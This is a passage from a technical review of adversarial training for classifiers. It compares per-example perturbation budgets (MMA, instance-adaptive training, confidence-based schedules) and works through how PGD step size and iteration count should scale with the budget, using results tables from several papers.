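Strong concavity also removes the main difficulty. It forces the worst perturbation to move smoothly when the weights change, which is how the proofs obtain β = L_θx L_xθ/μ + L_θθ. The other two constants limit how fast the gradients change with the weights. As μ approaches zero, β grows without limit and the bound becomes useless. Liu and colleagues found that the worst perturbation can jump after a tiny change in the weights, and *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that, at some points, there can be no limit on how fast the gradient of the adversarial loss changes with the weights. The theorems also guarantee only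 a small average gradient, which even a network that gives every image the same answer can have.

### How the methods fared in later tests

Pang and colleagues tested early-stopped attacks in 2020 under the same recipe that they used for budget warm-ups. They followed Zhang and colleagues and increased the number of extra steps by one at each of two chosen epochs:

| Extra steps increase at | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WideResNet, clean | WideResNet, AutoAttack |
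|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack throughout | 82.52% | 48.51% | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| Epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 46.60% | 88.29% | 50.19% |
| Epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 46.04% | 88.25% | 49.44% |
| Epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 45.96% | 88.81% | 49.81% |

Early stopping raised clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points and lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 2 to 3. Accuracy under 10-step PGD fell by at most 1.1 points, so the weaker test missed more than half of the loss in robustness. In the same study, budget warm-ups lowered AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.5 points but raised clean accuracy much less. Early stopping ought to trade robustness for clean accuracy in this way, since it keeps many perturbations below the full budget throughout training.

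A version of friendly training built on TRADES looked more competitive in 2020. The WideResNet that Zhang and colleagues published scored 53.51% under AutoAttack, but Pang and colleagues retrained a TRADES network with a higher weight decay and reached 53.94% without stopping attacks early. Pang and colleagues also point to benchmarks in which stopping the whole training run at the right epoch gave about as much robustness as almost every refinement of PGD training proposed until then. Stopping the run early is a simpler remedy for the overfitting that Cai and colleagues designed their curriculum to prevent.

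More recent work treats these methods mainly as ways to regularize training or as earlier examples of a curriculum. *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training* (2024) describes friendly training as regularization through mild attacks and *SAT* as a way to smooth the loss. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues trained their large CIFAR-10 models with ten attack steps of size 2/255, a setting that Amata approaches only at the end of training. Ngnawé and colleagues returned to curricula for fine-tuning in 2025, but they scheduled the perturbation budget.

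## The case for a separate budget for each example

A fixed budget and a rising schedule both give every image in an epoch the same nominal budget. But images differ in margin, so any shared budget is too large for some and too small for others. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) illustrates the problem with two CIFAR-10 training images. The first shows a bird that a perturbation of 8/255 can make look like a deer. A network that learns to classify everything within 8/255 of that image as a bird will misclassify some real deer. The second shows a deer that stays recognizable under much larger perturbations, so training could safely use a budget above 8/255 for that image.

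Friendly training produces perturbations of different sizes, but only as a side effect of stopping the attack early. Other methods set each image's budget explicitly.

### Training each image at its own boundary

According to the margin theorem, a successful training step is sure to increase an image's margin only when the budget equals that margin. Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, the main method that Ding and colleagues propose, aims for that budget on every image. Its objective is:

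$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{i\in S^+}\max\{0,\;d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\}\;+\;\beta\sum_{j\in S^-}J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

S⁺ is the set of images that the network classifies correctly, and S⁻ is the set it misclassifies. The first sum falls as margins grow, until they reach the cap d_max. The second sum is an ordinary classification loss J with weight β, so the network learns to classify an image correctly before it learns to resist perturbations of that image.

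Increasing a margin by gradient descent requires knowing how the margin changes with the weights. Ding and colleagues prove that lowering the loss at the shortest perturbation that fools the network increases the margin. For example, if the loss rises by 1 for every 1/255 of perturbation, lowering the loss by 0.5 at the boundary moves the boundary outward by about 0.5/255.

Each training step therefore has to find the boundary, which MMA does as follows for every correctly classified image:

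1. Run 10-step PGD, using the length stored for this image in the previous epoch as the budget.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and vary only its length. If the network still gives the right answer, search longer perturbations, up to 1.05 times d_max. If it gives a wrong answer, search shorter ones.
3. Halve the search range ten times to locate the length at which the loss crosses zero.
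4. Store that length, and train on the image perturbed by that amount if the length is below d_max.

Suppose the cap is 32/255, the stored length is 6/255, and PGD fails to change the network's answer. The search then covers lengths from 6/255 to 33.6/255 and first tries the midpoint, 19.8/255. If the network misclassifies the example at that length, the boundary lies between 6/255 and 19.8/255, so the next try is 12.9/255. After ten tries, the remaining range is about 0.03/255 wide.

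The stored length is somewhat less accurate than its precision suggests. It may be too long, because the search follows a single direction and a shorter successful perturbation may exist in another. The smoothed logit margin loss used in the search also makes it too short, because the loss reaches zero slightly before the network's prediction changes.

The bisection adds ten forward computations to each training step. Each takes less compute than an attack iteration because it needs no backward computation. MMA also trains on unmodified images alongside the perturbed ones, which adds up to one extra pass to the weight update.

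Ding and colleagues added the unmodified images after finding that the original objective made the loss very flat around each image, which left PGD little gradient to follow. With a cap of 32/255, a network trained without them had 53.70% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, but only 46.31% once the researchers added attacks made on other networks, because attacks using its own gradients had missed many harmful perturbations. In the final version, a correctly classified image contributes one third of its ordinary loss and two thirds of its loss at the boundary. This reduced the gap between the two accuracies from 7.4 points to 3.0. Surprisingly, it also lowered clean accuracy, from 86.11% to 84.36%, presumably because the attacks used in training became more effective.

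### What MMA training gained

The margins that Ding and colleagues tracked during training support the idea. MMA, the per-image method, cut the share of training images with near-zero margins from 37.8% to 20.4%. Still, one in five remained almost undefended, and networks usually do worse on new images.

The accuracy results are more mixed. The table gives Ding and colleagues' 2018 figures for CIFAR-10 under their large pool of PGD attacks. It includes TRADES, which combines the ordinary loss with a penalty for changing the network's output under attack:

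| Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, 8/255 | 85.14% | 67.73% | 46.47% | 26.63% | 12.33% | 1.56% |
| Fixed budget, 16/255 | 68.86% | 57.99% | 46.09% | 33.64% | 22.73% | 7.01% |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.59% | 67.96% | 43.42% | 24.07% | 11.45% | 1.43% |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.56% | 66.92% | 46.89% | 29.83% | 16.55% | 3.25% |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.36% | 64.82% | 47.18% | 31.49% | 18.91% | 4.77% |
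| TRADES | 84.92% | 70.96% | 52.92% | 33.04% | 18.23% | 3.57% |

MMA's main advantage is that its cap is easy to choose. Raising the cap from 12/255 to 32/255 lowered clean accuracy by 4 points, whereas raising a fixed budget from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered it by 16 points, and training failed with a fixed budget of 24/255. No network in the table is robust at budgets near 32/255, but a cap that high did little harm because each image's budget depends on the margin it has reached.

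With the highest cap, MMA roughly matched training at a fixed budget of 8/255 on clean images and against 8/255 attacks, and did 6.6 points better against 16/255 attacks. The network trained at a fixed 16/255 was more robust to those larger attacks, however. MMA is therefore attractive when the attacker's budget is unknown, but these results give little reason to prefer it when that budget is known.

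TRADES is a stronger competitor to MMA, even though it uses one fixed budget. It was more accurate than the MMA model with the highest cap, both on clean images and at every tested budget up to 12/255, and it led by 5.7 points at 8/255. Its average accuracy over clean images and all eight test budgets was also higher, at 30.46% against 29.39%. Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES network instead of training it themselves, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. They suggest combining the two methods.

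On MNIST, MMA gave no improvement over linear warm-up under ℓ∞ attacks. Under ℓ2 attacks, networks trained with a shared budget reached 44.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 3.0, while MMA seemed to level off at about 40%. The more robust networks had somewhat lower clean accuracy.

These experiments did not use AutoAttack. Ding and colleagues did try a gradient-free attack on 100 test images, and it found nothing that PGD had missed. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample is small.

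### Raising and lowering budgets by trial

Balaji and colleagues adjust each budget by trial and error instead of locating the boundary. In each epoch, they attack an image at its stored budget plus a small amount γ. If the network still classifies the image correctly, they propose the larger budget. Otherwise they attack again at the stored budget, and propose keeping it if the network classifies the image correctly or lowering it by γ if it doesn't. They then move the stored budget a tenth of the way to the proposed value. On CIFAR-10, γ is 1.9/255, so a budget can change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch.

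Each trial is a PGD attack, and another attack then produces the training image. A training step therefore takes two or three attacks instead of one, so this search takes much more computation than MMA's bisection. Balaji and colleagues saved some computation on ImageNet by using 10 iterations for the trials and 30 for the final attack.

A network with random weights gets most images wrong, which would make the budgets shrink rapidly. To prevent this, Balaji and colleagues begin with 5 or 10 epochs at a fixed 8/255. They call this phase a warm-up, although the budget doesn't rise during it. Their 2019 experiments also tested the method without it. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then robust accuracy at 8/255 under 1,000-step PGD:

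| Data and network | Fixed budget throughout | Adaptive from the start | Fixed phase, then adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.20% / 42.36% | 89.62% / 38.08% | 87.26% / 41.16% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 86.85% / 44.84% | 92.62% / 41.11% | 90.67% / 46.54% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.11% / 19.91% | 68.34% / 13.30% | 63.90% / 17.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 59.58% / 25.49% | 75.48% / 13.71% | 68.80% / 24.36% |

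On CIFAR-100, the fixed phase raised robust accuracy by 3.8 points for ResNet-18 and 10.7 points for the WideResNet, but lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 and 6.7 points, respectively. The phase took up less than a tenth of training, so early exposure to the full budget seems to have a lasting effect.

The full method raised clean accuracy by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100 compared with a fixed budget, while robust accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +1.7 points. Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every fixed budget from 1/255 to 8/255, and none had as good a combination of clean and robust accuracy. The second comparison is stronger evidence because it rules out the possibility that the method only matches the results of a smaller fixed budget.

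The baselines are weak, however. A year later, Pang and colleagues trained a fixed-budget ResNet-18 with similar clean accuracy, and it scored 6 points higher under AutoAttack than the earlier fixed-budget model had under PGD, a weaker attack. They also trained a ResNet-18 on early-stopped attacks, without any budget search. Its accuracy was close to the adaptive-budget model's on clean images and more than 5 points higher on attacked images.

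The WideResNet results on CIFAR-10 also give reason for caution. The network's accuracy under PGD rose by 1.7 points, but its accuracy against attacks made on a separately trained copy fell from 62.77% to 58.20%. Both should have risen if the network had become more robust in general.

### Hard images at the target budget

The main objection to separate budgets is that they may favor images that are already robust. Increasing an easy image's margin from 10/255 to 14/255 adds nothing to robust accuracy at 8/255, while a hard image that trains at only 3/255 will probably remain vulnerable. A method can therefore increase the average margin and still lower robust accuracy at the target budget. The rule of Balaji and colleagues is especially open to this objection because every successful attack lowers the image's budget, so the network trains with the smallest perturbations on the images it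 defends worst.

Their 2019 ImageNet results show the problem clearly. They compared ResNet-50 networks trained with adaptive budgets and with a fixed budget of 16/255:

| Test budget | Fixed, 16/255 | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

The adaptive network gained almost 12 points of accuracy on clean images and lost 13 at the target budget. Two larger ResNets lost between 12 and 16 points at 16/255. Each attack was aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class. This is harder than causing any error, so all the robust accuracies are higher than a standard test would give. Balaji and colleagues did not train an ImageNet network at a smaller fixed budget, which might have produced the same trade-off with less computation.

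One reply is that a fixed budget also leaves hard images poorly defended, as the many near-zero margins in Ding and colleagues' experiment show. Another is that some hard images cannot be defended at the target budget, because the perturbation actually turns a bird into a deer. Both replies are reasonable at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where adaptive budgets did little harm to robust accuracy. They're less convincing on ImageNet, where fixed-budget training defended many of the images that the adaptive network failed to defend.

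The objection applies less to MMA, which trains each correctly classified image at its boundary and keeps pushing that boundary outward. Lowering MMA's cap from 32/255 to 12/255, which stops it from further increasing margins that are already large, reduced robust accuracy at 8/255 by 3.8 points. This suggests that training on large-margin images was not coming at the expense of harder ones.

### Finding the budget during the attack

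A training method can also search for the budget within a single attack, without a record of earlier epochs. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) do this in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*. They measure the size of a perturbation by the Wasserstein distance, which depends on how much brightness must move between pixels and how far. A budget of 0.1 lets an attacker move 10% of an image's total brightness by one pixel.

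On CIFAR-10, the attack begins with a budget of 0.01 and multiplies it by 1.5 after every five iterations. It stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image, or after 50 iterations, when the budget has reached 0.38. Images with larger margins therefore get larger perturbations. The budget at which the attack succeeds is only a rough estimate of the margin, because each increase is large and five iterations may not be enough to find a successful perturbation even when one exists.

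Wong and colleagues wanted to avoid choosing a single budget, partly because a network trained at one budget can abruptly lose its robustness just above that budget. The search for each example's budget adds no separate attack and can save time by ending early. This matters because keeping a perturbation within a Wasserstein budget is slow. By their timings, each projection takes 0.6 to 0.8 seconds for a batch of 100 images, so the projections in a full 50-iteration attack take at least half a minute.

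In 2019 the resulting ResNet-18 reached 80.7% clean accuracy and 76% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, compared with 3% robust accuracy for an ordinary network. Wong and colleagues did not train a network against the same attack at a fixed budget, so the result shows that adversarial training works for Wasserstein perturbations but not whether the search helped.

*Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) sets a separate budget for each image within the rising cap of a shared schedule. For each image x, the method runs one PGD attack at the current cap to produce x_pgd, and then searches the straight line between the two:

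$$x_{\text{adv}}(\alpha)=\alpha\,x_{\text{pgd}}+(1-\alpha)\,x,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1$$

A binary search finds the largest fraction α of the perturbation at which the probability of the predicted class exceeds that of the correct class by no more than a threshold ρ. If the attack at the cap exceeds this threshold, the search shortens the perturbation so that the training image lies slightly past the decision boundary. Otherwise, α is 1 and the image receives the whole perturbation, as it would under an ordinary schedule. This addresses a weakness of shared schedules, which cannot keep the budget near every image's margin.

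The search needs only a few forward computations, but it relies on a shortened perturbation being about as harmful as a new PGD attack of the same length. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna compared the two losses on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and found that their ratio was usually close to 1. They designed the method for training sets in which most images are unlabeled and a separately trained network supplies provisional labels, so their work is not a direct test of combined budgets in ordinary adversarial training.

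### Budgets based on confidence and uncertainty

Recent methods try to avoid the search by predicting a suitable budget from the network's behaviour. Mitkiy, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling*, set each image's budget with the formula:

$$\varepsilon_x=\varepsilon_{\min}+\lambda\,\sigma(x)$$

The score σ(x), which ranges from 0 to 1, is a weighted average of three signals: the size of the loss gradient at the image, how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes, and how much its predictions vary when random units are switched off. The last signal requires three extra forward passes.

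All three signals tend to be high for images near a decision boundary, so those images get the largest budgets. This is the opposite of what MMA does, and according to the margin theorem, it can cause a training step to shrink the margin.

Mitkiy and colleagues report that a WideResNet-34-10 trained with their method on CIFAR-10 scored 53.1% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.8% for a fixed budget and 50.5% for MMA. But Pang and colleagues had reached a score less than a point lower in 2020 with the same architecture and a fixed budget, so most of the 8-point gain disappears against a better baseline. Mitkiy and colleagues also give no values for ε_min, λ or the three weights, report no repeated runs, and do not compare their method with that of Balaji and colleagues.

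In a follow-up, *Learnable Dynamic Epsilon Scheduling for Instance-Aware Adversarial Training*, Mitkiy, Johnson and colleagues (2025) replace the weighted average with a small neural network, which they train together with the classifier to minimize the same adversarial loss. A larger budget can never reduce the worst-case loss, so the small network could lower the loss by giving every image the smallest budget. Mitkiy and colleagues don't explain what prevents this.

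The follow-up reports 53.3% under AutoAttack for the learned rule and 50.8% for the weighted average, which had scored 53.1% in the first paper. Scores for the same kind of rule differ by 2.3 points between the papers, almost as much as the 2.5 points credited to learning. Neither paper is good evidence that large budgets suit uncertain images.

*Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested different budgets for different examples when training with one-step attacks. Such training is prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks. The experiments divided each batch into four groups by the network's confidence in the correct class, and raised the budget from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training tolerated the increase for the most confident group, but large budgets for the least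 confident images tended to cause a collapse. In a finer test with 32 groups, lowering the budget of the least confident group to 4/255 raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and robust accuracy by about half a point.

Their method ranks the 128 images in each batch by confidence. With the published settings, roughly the eight least confident images get a budget of 4/255, the eight most confident get 12/255, and nearly all the others stay at 8/255. The printed formula gives these budgets only if the ranking starts with the least confident image, although the text describes the opposite order. Ranking requires at most one extra forward pass per step, so it takes far less computation than a search.

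On CIFAR-10, the resulting ResNet-18 scored 60.44% under 10-step PGD, 4 points above the best earlier one-step method in the comparison. It had no such lead under AutoAttack, where it scored 48.08%, compared with 48.06% for TDAT, the method Zhao and colleagues built on, and 48.94% for FGSM-PGK, another one-step method.

The separate budgets account for only a small part of the PGD result, because the method also changes the training labels and adds a smoothing penalty. When Zhao and colleagues removed only the separate budgets, clean accuracy fell from 82.67% to 81.70% and accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 60.44% to 59.54%.

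## How step size and attack iterations should follow the budget

As a schedule raises the budget ε, PGD's step size α or its number of iterations K should rise too. If both stay fixed, the attack is too coarse at small budgets and may be unable to use the full budget when ε is large.

### How far an attack can travel

Each iteration moves a pixel value by at most α, so K iterations move it by at most Kα. An attack that starts from the unmodified image can reach the edge of the allowed range only if:

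$$K\alpha\ge\varepsilon$$

After a random start, a value may begin at one edge and have to travel to the other, a distance of 2ε. If Kα is exactly 2ε, the values that start farthest away arrive on the last iteration and have no time to adjust. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at a range of budgets in 2017, they took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, so that the attack could reach the edge from any starting point and still move along it. For any number of iterations, the same rule is:

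$$\alpha=\frac{2.5\,\varepsilon}{K}\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad K=\frac{2.5\,\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

A total step length of 2.5 times the budget is a rule of thumb, and Mądry and colleagues trained with less. On CIFAR-10, their 7 steps of 2/255 cover 14/255, or 1.75 times the budget. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 cover 0.4, or 1.33 times the budget. If each value starts at a uniformly random point in its range and its gradient never changes sign, its distance to the edge it moves toward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2ε. The share of values that can reach that edge is then Kα/(2ε), which is 87.5% on CIFAR-10 and 67% on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network was still fairly robust under AutoAttack, so training doesn't seem to require every value to be able to reach the edge.

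In practice, gradients change sign between steps, so pixel values move less far. If the sign were random at every step, ten steps of 2/255 would typically move a value by about 2√10/255, or roughly 6/255, instead of 20/255. An attack that meets the reach condition can therefore use the whole budget, but may not.

### What happens when only the budget changes

Suppose that a schedule raises the budget while the attack keeps taking ten steps of 2/255. Budgets in this table are in units of 1/255, and the last column again assumes gradients that never change sign:

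| Budget ε | Step as a share of ε | Farthest travel, Kα/ε | Steps from centre to edge | Values that can reach the edge from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200% | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 5 | 2 | 100% |
| 8 | 25% | 2.5 | 4 | 100% |
| 16 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 8 | 62.5% |
| 32 | 6.25% | 0.63 | out of reach | 31% |

At a budget of 1/255, each step is as long as the whole range from −1/255 to 1/255. Nearly every step overshoots and the projection clips it, so the attack can only switch each value between the two ends of the range. This probably does little harm, because the loss is often close to linear at small budgets, where Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM and PGD produce similar perturbations. But it wastes computation, since one step would do almost as well as ten.

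The problem is more serious at 32/255. An attack that starts from the unmodified image can change a pixel value by at most 20/255, so raising the budget from 20/255 to 32/255 has no effect on the training images. A random start partly hides the problem because many pixels start far from their original values, but most still can't reach the edge of the budget their gradient points to.

### When PGD is weaker than a single step

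An experiment on network-traffic records shows how much this can distort a result. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small neural network that detects intrusions in the UNSW-NB15 dataset. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and tested nine budgets, evenly spaced from 0.033 to 0.30, along with unmodified records. PGD took ten steps at every budget.

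With a step size of 0.01, PGD did less damage than FGSM, even though it took ten gradient steps instead of one. Rajhans and Khawarev then varied the step size. The last column below gives accuracy averaged over all the budgets, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The two middle columns follow from the reach condition for an attack that starts at the original record:

| Attack | Farthest travel | Budgets with the edge in reach | Average accuracy |
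|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full budget | 9 of 9 | 71.3% |
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 1 of 9 | 77.6% |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 3 of 9 | 76.1% |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 6 of 9 | 72.4% |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.50 | 9 of 9 | 67.9% |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 1.00 | 9 of 9 | 67.4% |

PGD beat FGSM only at the two step sizes that let it reach the edge at every budget.

Clipping places a value exactly on the edge of the budget, and ten steps of 0.01 add up to 0.10, so the attack can use the whole budget when it is small but falls short when it is large. Rajhans and Khawarev wrongly explain the result by arguing that the projection keeps clipping the attack at small budgets, so it never reaches the edge, while at a budget of 0.30 the ten steps add up to the full budget. They also call the effect specific to normalized tabular data, but the same arithmetic applies to images. Two of the PGD baselines in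 the Amata experiments fell short in the same way.

Their remedy, a step size of ε/K at each budget, is an improvement but only just meets the reach condition, because a value gets to the edge only if its gradient has the same sign in every iteration. With ten iterations, a single reversal leaves it 20% short. Cai and colleagues used the same step size in their curriculum, so their attacks had the same limitation.

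### Scaling the step or adding iterations

There are two ways to keep the attack in proportion to the budget. One is to hold K constant and scale the step size, and the other is to hold the step size constant and let K grow. Applying the 2.5 rule to the same five budgets gives these settings, with ε and α in units of 1/255:

| Budget ε | Step size α if K = 10 | Iterations K if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
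| 1 | 0.25 | 2 (rounded up from 1.25) |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 10 |
| 16 | 4 | 20 |
| 32 | 8 | 40 |

Scaling the step size with the budget keeps the computation per update constant. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains one set of networks with ten attack steps of 0.25ε. These add up to 2.5ε, as the 2.5 rule requires. Amata's setting of α = τ/K follows the same rule, since its τ of 20/255 is 2.5 times its budget of 8/255.

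De Palma's main networks are designed so that software can prove their robustness. They train on clean images for one epoch, and then the budget rises from zero to its target, which takes 80 epochs on CIFAR-10. In most settings, the attack takes a single step of 10ε from a random start. A step that long always ends on the edge of the allowed range, so the random start affects only where the attack measures the gradient. For a target of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, De Palma instead uses eight steps, each a quarter of an enlarged budget. Together they add up to twice that budget, just enough to cross from one edge to the other. Both step sizes are multiples of the budget, so they don't need retuning as it rises.

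Shaeiri and colleagues kept the step size constant and increased the number of attack iterations, K, with the budget. On CIFAR-10, they used steps of 2/255, with 10 iterations at a budget of 8/255, 20 at 16/255 and 40 at 32/255. On MNIST, they used steps of 0.05, with 15 iterations at a budget of 0.3 and 20 at 0.4. In a rising schedule, the early epochs therefore require less computation.

Scaling the step size and adding iterations let the attack reach equally far, but larger steps search less precisely. At a budget of 32/255, the scaled step is 8/255, the same size as the single FGSM step that failed as a training attack on CIFAR-10. If the loss curves noticeably within that distance, steps of this size can miss the worst perturbations whatever the budget. In the MNIST tests by Shaeiri and colleagues, smaller steps and more iterations found perturbations that larger steps missed. Adding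 iterations therefore looks safer at large budgets if there is enough computing time, although this evidence comes from testing, not from a direct comparison in training.

### Choosing a step size within reach

Step sizes that can reach the edge of the budget still vary in how well they work. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) compared fixed steps from ε down to ε/75 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each attack ran for 150 iterations, so even the smallest step could cross the whole range. A step of ε/10 worked best on average for ℓ∞ budgets, while ε/4 was the best or close to it for ℓ2. These fractions don't carry over directly to training, because with only ten iterations, steps of ε/10 barely reach the edge.

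A step of ε/4 has since become common regardless of the number of iterations. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) uses it with 20 iterations, for a total travel of 5ε. The loss levelled off before the last iteration at both budgets tested.

#### How APGD adapts its step size

AutoAttack's APGD avoids the choice by adjusting the step size as it runs. Croce and Hein reasoned that large steps are good for exploring the ball and small ones for refining the best perturbation found. The attack works as follows:

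1. Start with a step size of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range.
2. At each update, combine 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous movement, so that the attack doesn't change direction too abruptly.
3. At preset checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged and the highest loss found hasn't improved since.
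4. After halving, return to the perturbation with the highest loss so far and continue from there.

The checkpoints get closer together as the attack goes on. With 100 iterations, they come at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255. If it halves at each of the first three checkpoints, it is 2/255 after iteration 57. The starting step size is a multiple of the budget ε, and the checkpoints depend only on the number of iterations K, so the user doesn't have to adjust anything when the budget changes.

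In 2020 Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. The PGD versions used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, with or without momentum (the carry-over in step 2). With cross-entropy loss, APGD found lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models, but the average difference was small. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the most reliable fixed setting, ε/4 with momentum, and 54.00% under APGD. With the loss that ignores the scale of the model's outputs, the figures were 50.47% and 48.53%.

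#### Why a fixed step stops making progress

Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) show in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* why extra iterations often achieve nothing when the step size is fixed. If the highest loss lies between two points one step apart, the gradient at each point sends the attack to the other, and it never lands in between. PGD uses no randomness after its starting point, so once it returns to an earlier perturbation, it repeats the same cycle forever.

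Researchers ran PGD with steps of ε/4 and up to 1,000 iterations on networks from RobustBench. On four of the five ImageNet networks, the attack typically entered a cycle within 72 to 88 iterations when it failed to fool the network. When it succeeded, it typically needed only three iterations. Training attacks of about ten iterations will therefore usually end before a cycle begins, so APGD's ability to escape cycles probably matters more in testing than in training.

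Doldo and colleagues also report that fixed-step PGD was stronger than APGD on five of seven CIFAR networks, sometimes by about 11 points. Gaps that large are suspicious because AutoAttack relies heavily on APGD, and its published results for the same CIFAR-10 networks were within 3 points of the paper's PGD results. Doldo and colleagues probably didn't run APGD as its designers intended.

### The best attack may not make the best defence

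Kinfu and Vidal (2022), in *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, measured how the best step size depends on the budget and tested whether that step size is also best for training. They used a 3D ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network that processes several video frames together, pretrained on more than 650,000 videos from Kinetics-700. They fine-tuned it on UCF101, which contains 13,320 clips of 101 human actions.

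They first attacked the network after ordinary training, varied α and K, and plotted the resulting loss as a surface. At budgets of 4 and 8, only a narrow range of step sizes gave the highest loss. Smaller steps produced very weak attacks. Larger steps also reduced the loss, which became flat once α reached 2ε, because a step of 2ε or more always ends on an edge of the allowed perturbation range and lengthening it further changes nothing.

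The best step was about 1 at a budget of 4 and about 1.8 at a budget of 8. Kinfu and Vidal repeated the search for budgets from 1 to 12 and fitted a straight line:

$$\hat\alpha\approx 0.2\,(\varepsilon+1)$$

The line gives step sizes of 1.0, 1.8 and 2.6 at budgets of 4, 8 and 12. The 2.5 rule with ten iterations gives 1, 2 and 3, so the two agree fairly well, although the rule comes from geometry and the line from measured losses. This agreement supports scaling the step with the budget, at least up to 12.

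After ten epochs of adversarial training at a budget of 8, a wider range of step sizes worked well, and the original best step size was still among them. Kinfu and Vidal conclude that the step size α doesn't need to change during training if the budget is fixed. In a budget schedule, the step size should therefore depend on the current budget, not the epoch.

They then trained networks with different budgets and step sizes and attacked each one using the best step size for the test budget. The last three rows are methods with a varying budget:

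| Training | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 12 | ε = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3% | 2.65% | 2.38% | 2.11% | 1.89% |
| Budget 8, best attack step (1.8) | 28.8% | 20.5% | 13.9% | 10.6% | 9.39% |
| Budget 8, half that step (0.9) | 72.9% | 40.0% | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.22% |
| Budget 8, step 8 | 64.1% | 39.9% | 23.3% | 13.6% | 10.6% |
| Budget 4, step 4 | 70.1% | 40.5% | 19.9% | 12.8% | 10.4% |
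| Budget 12, step 12 | 34.3% | 24.8% | 17.8% | 13.5% | 12.1% |
| Random budgets, 0 to 12 | 54.5% | 38.3% | 25.7% | 18.7% | 16.0% |
| Falling budget, 12 to 0 | 47.8% | 24.4% | 11.5% | 6.61% | 5.40% |
| Rising budget, 0 to 12 | 61.1% | 42.2% | 29.2% | 21.0% | 17.2% |

The step size that maximized the loss gave a worse defence. At a test budget of 8, the network trained with it scored 13.9%, compared with 23.3% for one trained with a step of 8. The loss-maximizing step is larger, which makes the attack crude, because a value that has reached an edge of the allowed range can only stay there, return to the centre or move to the opposite edge.

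The most likely explanation is that the strongest attack kept the network from learning the task, since the network's clean accuracy was only 28.8%. Ngnawé and colleagues saw similar failures when they fine-tuned backbones that, like this one, came from ordinary pretraining, using a fixed budget. The result therefore doesn't show that training with weak attacks generally produces better defences. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues found that stopping attacks early lowered robustness.

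Half the best step size also gave a better defence at this budget, but the network trained with it may have been trained on smaller perturbations. With a step size of 0.9, an attack starting from the unmodified video needs at least nine iterations to reach the budget's limit of 8.

Kinfu and Vidal also claim that training at a smaller budget than the test budget gives better robustness, but their figures don't support this. When the step size equalled the budget, training at a budget of 4 gave 19.9% accuracy at a test budget of 8, and training at 8 gave 23.3%.

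#### Rising and falling budgets on video

When the budget varied during training, Kinfu and Vidal set the step size equal to the current budget, so the attack could always use the full budget. At a test budget of 8, training with a rising budget gave 29.2% accuracy, compared with 23.3% for a fixed budget of 8 and 11.5% for a falling budget. The rising budget also did better than the fixed one at every other test budget, but its clean accuracy was 3 points lower.

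The comparison with the fixed budget is not quite fair, because the rising budget ended at 12 and the fixed one never exceeded 8. But exposure to larger perturbations can't be the whole explanation, since training at a fixed 12 gave only 17.8%. Raising the budget to 8 and then holding it there would have been a better test of the schedule itself, but Kinfu and Vidal don't report that experiment.

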